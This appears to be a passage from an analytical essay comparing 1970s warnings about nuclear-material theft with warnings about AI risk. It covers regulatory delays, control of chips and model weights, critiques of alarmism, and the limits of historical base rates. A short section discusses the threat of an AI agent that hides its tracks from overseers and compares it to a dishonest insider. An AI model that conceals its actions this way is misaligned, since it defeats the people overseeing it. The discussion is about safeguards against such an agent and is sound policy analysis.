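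Critics accused both the people who warned about nuclear theft and those who warned about AI of alarmism, but had opposite suspicions about who benefited. In the nuclear case, they suspected that the alarm helped the industry's opponents, some of whom did use the risk of theft to argue against plutonium fuel.

With AI, critics suspect that the companies themselves benefit from the alarm. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction can double as advertising for a very powerful product. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) writes that apocalyptic talk feeds the hype and helps the companies raise money. Ball (2026) adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that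 most of their predictions have been wrong. By contrast, Joy wrote in 2000 that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers".

The charge has some force against an executive who needs investors to believe that AI will change everything. It has very little against Wiener, a professor, or against the safety researcher whose resignation preceded the September 2026 warnings. Even executives have mixed incentives, because a real slowdown would delay their products, though it might also protect the leading firms from rivals. A warning can also be both self-serving and true, so judging whether it is true still requires looking at the evidence.

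Ball's view of insiders would have surprised readers in 1974, who trusted Taylor largely because he had worked on bombs. The difference may be that Taylor had stopped building bombs by then.

The fear of publicity applies less well to the early AI warnings. A public warning about nuclear theft might have given somebody the idea, but nobody could have built an ultraintelligent machine after reading Wiener or Good. LeCun worried instead that the public would overreact. The risk of giving somebody the idea has returned with newer warnings about terrorists who use AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack might happen. Publishing it meant deciding, as Taylor had to, how much was safe to print.

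### From first warning to binding rule

The nuclear warnings seem to have produced rules much faster. The AEC's first general standards for physical protection came four years after Taylor began warning officials in private. The first comprehensive law on AI was the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. But the comparison changes a good deal with the choice of starting point:

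| Warning | First general rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer on smuggled bombs, 1946 | AEC protection standards, 1970 | 24 |
| Taylor in private, 1966 | AEC protection standards, 1970 | 4 |
| Wiener, 1960 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 64 |
| Joy, 2000 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 24 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 10 |

If Oppenheimer's remark about New York counts as the first nuclear warning, the delay after it was as long as the one after Joy's essay. It is also not obvious that a legislature should have acted on Wiener's lecture in 1960, when the most advanced learning machine played checkers.

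It may be fairer to compare how long each government took to act once the hazard was in private hands. American companies had been handling bomb material for over a decade when the AEC wrote its first general standards, whereas the European law came less than two years after ChatGPT. The AI rules were quick by this measure, but Bostrom and the 2023 statement had little to do with that. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before most of the public had thought about the question, and Hatz notes that it borrows from product safety law.

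The reason for action is clearer in the nuclear case, where a loss of uranium at a specific plant prompted the first standards. People who gave early warnings about AI had no comparable incident to cite.

The US government had to improvise. In October 2026, Lawfare described the events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine the strongest models before release, and it stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could offer them again from 1 July.

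An agency could stop a product within days, using powers that Congress had created to control exports. The NRC worked more slowly and more openly. Its upgrade rule took more than two years of drafts and public comments, and at the end the companies knew what they had to do. That process would have been too slow for an AI model due for release the following week.

Public opinion was probably a stronger force in 2026 than in the 1970s. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of American adults thought so, including majorities in both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In 1976, Californians had voted about two to one against restricting nuclear plants. The poll and the vote are not really comparable, since it is easier to tell a pollster that something is moving too fast than to vote for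 a law that might raise your electricity bill.

### What a regulator could control

Taylor's remedy depended on the fact that a bomb needs scarce material, which guards can protect and which leaves a vault short when stolen. Joy saw in 2000 that his own subject had no equivalent. Ideas do not need mining or refining, he wrote, and anyone can copy them freely.

The nearest substitute for bomb material in AI is the advanced computer chip. Few companies can make the best chips, and developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model. Hatz describes several proposals to control chips as governments control bomb material. She also reports two weaknesses that supporters concede. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. And once a developer has trained a model, other people can run it from a file of numbers, called its weights, without repeating the training.

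Material accountancy would be useless for guarding a file that contains an AI model, because copying the file leaves the original in place and creates no shortage to detect. The company has to catch the copying itself. The thief would also have less left to do than a plutonium thief, who must still build a bomb, because the model is already built and he needs only the computers to run it.

In the 1970s there was also a regulator, the AEC, to set rules. It did this badly at first, but critics knew where to complain, and GAO could report to Congress on its performance. According to Hatz, some writers on AI now take the NRC as a model and want developers to prove that a system's risks are below a set limit. The plant audits suggest that an AI company, like the nuclear plants, might follow every rule without being safe.

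#### Thieves, or the machine itself

The two debates differed most in what people feared. Everyone in the 1970s debate, from Taylor to Jenkins, was arguing about what human beings might do with plutonium, while Wiener, Good and Bostrom were mainly concerned with what the machine itself might do, even in the hands of decent people.

This difference affects nearly every argument the nuclear experts used. Jenkins could study what terrorists wanted and conclude that mass murder would usually hurt their cause, but there is no comparable evidence about a machine that nobody has built. Jackson told ABC News that people do not know what goals the models will eventually develop. The NRC could tell a plant to prepare for three armed men or a larger group, while an AI developer has to prepare for a system whose abilities may grow after the safeguards are in place.

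The nearest nuclear equivalent to an AI agent that hides its tracks is the dishonest employee. The NRC's principle that no single trusted person should be the only safeguard seems to apply quite well to such agents, but the background check does not.

The likeness is much closer for warnings about human misuse of AI. Joy, who worried about misuse as well, wrote that small groups would soon be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large plants or rare materials. Taylor had made a similar argument about small groups with plutonium. The Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism also covers this kind of threat. Jenkins's doubts about motive apply here, as do the doubts about practical skill. But Taylor's remedy of locking up the plutonium has no equivalent for the threat Joy described, because that threat doesn't depend on a scarce material.

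### What the remedies cost

Most people who gave early warnings about AI asked for very little. Wiener wanted people to think harder about what they were telling machines to do. In a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". The signers of the 2015 letter wanted research, and they soon got funding for some. Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Elon Musk had given $10 million for it. That is far less than the $141 million a year that the NRC's staff expected safeguards for plutonium fuel to cost, even before adjusting for forty years of inflation.

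Joy was the exception, because he asked people to give something up. He thought that defences against self-copying technology would be as dangerous as the technology itself, and that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant ceasing to develop the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets. Inspectors would have to examine companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. In 1975 Ayres had made much the same objection to guarding plutonium, but he thought it a reason to give up the technology, whereas Joy accepted the loss of privacy as a consequence of relinquishment.

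No government adopted Joy's proposal as a general policy. The United States did give up plutonium fuel in 1977, but that cost electricity customers very little, and the safeguards Taylor wanted would have been cheap too.

A general slowdown in AI would mean giving up much more, and the loss is hard to state because it consists mainly of delays to products and discoveries. The loss would also fall on companies with eager customers and investors. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter were careful to ask first for the tools to slow down, a much smaller request than an actual slowdown.

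Carter could stop reprocessing at home, but France, Britain and Japan continued. Similarly, a country that slows its own AI companies has no guarantee that others will follow, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

### The quarrel over nuclear analogies

Many specialists think comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons do more harm than good, and Hatz collects their objections. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, AI is a general technology with thousands. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, and progress is very fast. People also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

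Hatz accepts most of this but thinks the analogy can still be useful because it gives people a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. It also offers examples of failure, such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. And it makes bold proposals look less absurd, since serious people made equally bold ones in 1946.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) worries more about the effect on policy. She notes that a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to win the race for advanced AI, and that the energy secretary has called the race "Manhattan Project 2". But she finds the comparison helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a missile's direct damage,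 though, the harm from a released model depends on what many users later do with it.

Some of these objections don't apply to the theft alarm, which may be a reason to study it more. The alarm was about private companies, ordinary commerce and a danger that experts disputed, and nobody involved was trying to win a race. Plutonium recycle would have put a dangerous material into routine commercial use, which is closer to releasing an AI model than anything that happened at Los Alamos in 1945. The objection about Hiroshima still applies. Sceptics in the 1970s doubted that terrorists would get a bomb but agreed about what a bomb would do, whereas sceptics about AI often doubt that the catastrophe is possible at all.

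### What past alarms can say about this one

Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, thinks that the fear of AI repeats a serious mistake. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) says that American officials had imagined too much before the attacks of September 2001, although the usual account blames a failure of imagination. Their preoccupation in the 1990s with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological terrorism helped to distract them from the more ordinary threat that was growing. Lawson worked on the subject as a student intern in 1999, writing up cases for a database. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed because such weapons are very hard to make and use.

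He is right that the terrorists behind the worst attack in history used hijacked airliners, and that officials have limited attention. Jenkins had also expected terrorists to prefer methods they understood. But a precaution is a distraction only if it takes time or money from something better, and locks and exit searches at uranium plants probably took very little from the effort to stop hijackers. The same test would separate AI measures that take little time or money from those that take a lot.

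John Mueller, who has long argued that the danger of nuclear terrorism is exaggerated, now says the same about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) lists earlier predictions of doom, from the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization to Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Later fears concerned Japan, China and international terrorism. As those fears faded, he writes, the alarmists "were left with AI". He adds that people now warning about AI have protected themselves against being proved wrong, because if they give a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and everyone survives, they can say they were 90 percent right.

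That last point is correct, and it is a weakness in such forecasts. People would survive the decade nine times out of ten if the risk were 10 percent, and every time if it were zero, so ten safe years would favour the sceptic by only 10 to 9. People who want their warnings to be testable have to predict something that should happen earlier. The Belfer Center's nine predictions about terrorism were an attempt to do this.

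The list of failed alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. Mueller gives about nine. A simple rule for estimating a chance from a short record, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of trials. For nine alarms of which none came true, it gives

(0 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 9 percent,

almost the figure that Mueller finds extravagant. The rule is crude. It treats the alarms as alike and starts from the assumption that any rate of success is as likely as any other, which is generous to alarmists. Several of the nine were also about the same fear of nuclear war. And nobody could have compiled the list in a world where one of the worst predictions had come true. A reader who thinks most prophecies of doom are foolish to begin with will get a lower number, but mostly because of that belief and only partly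 because of the list.

For a single alarm, such as the one about nuclear theft, the same rule gives one chance in three, and nearly all of that figure comes from the starting assumption. Hatz quotes Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan and call this difficulty the "n=1 problem". He also quotes Toby Ord, who wrote about the Manhattan Project and notes that no one can observe how history would have gone otherwise. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous will learn more from studying AI systems than from how Taylor's warning turned out.
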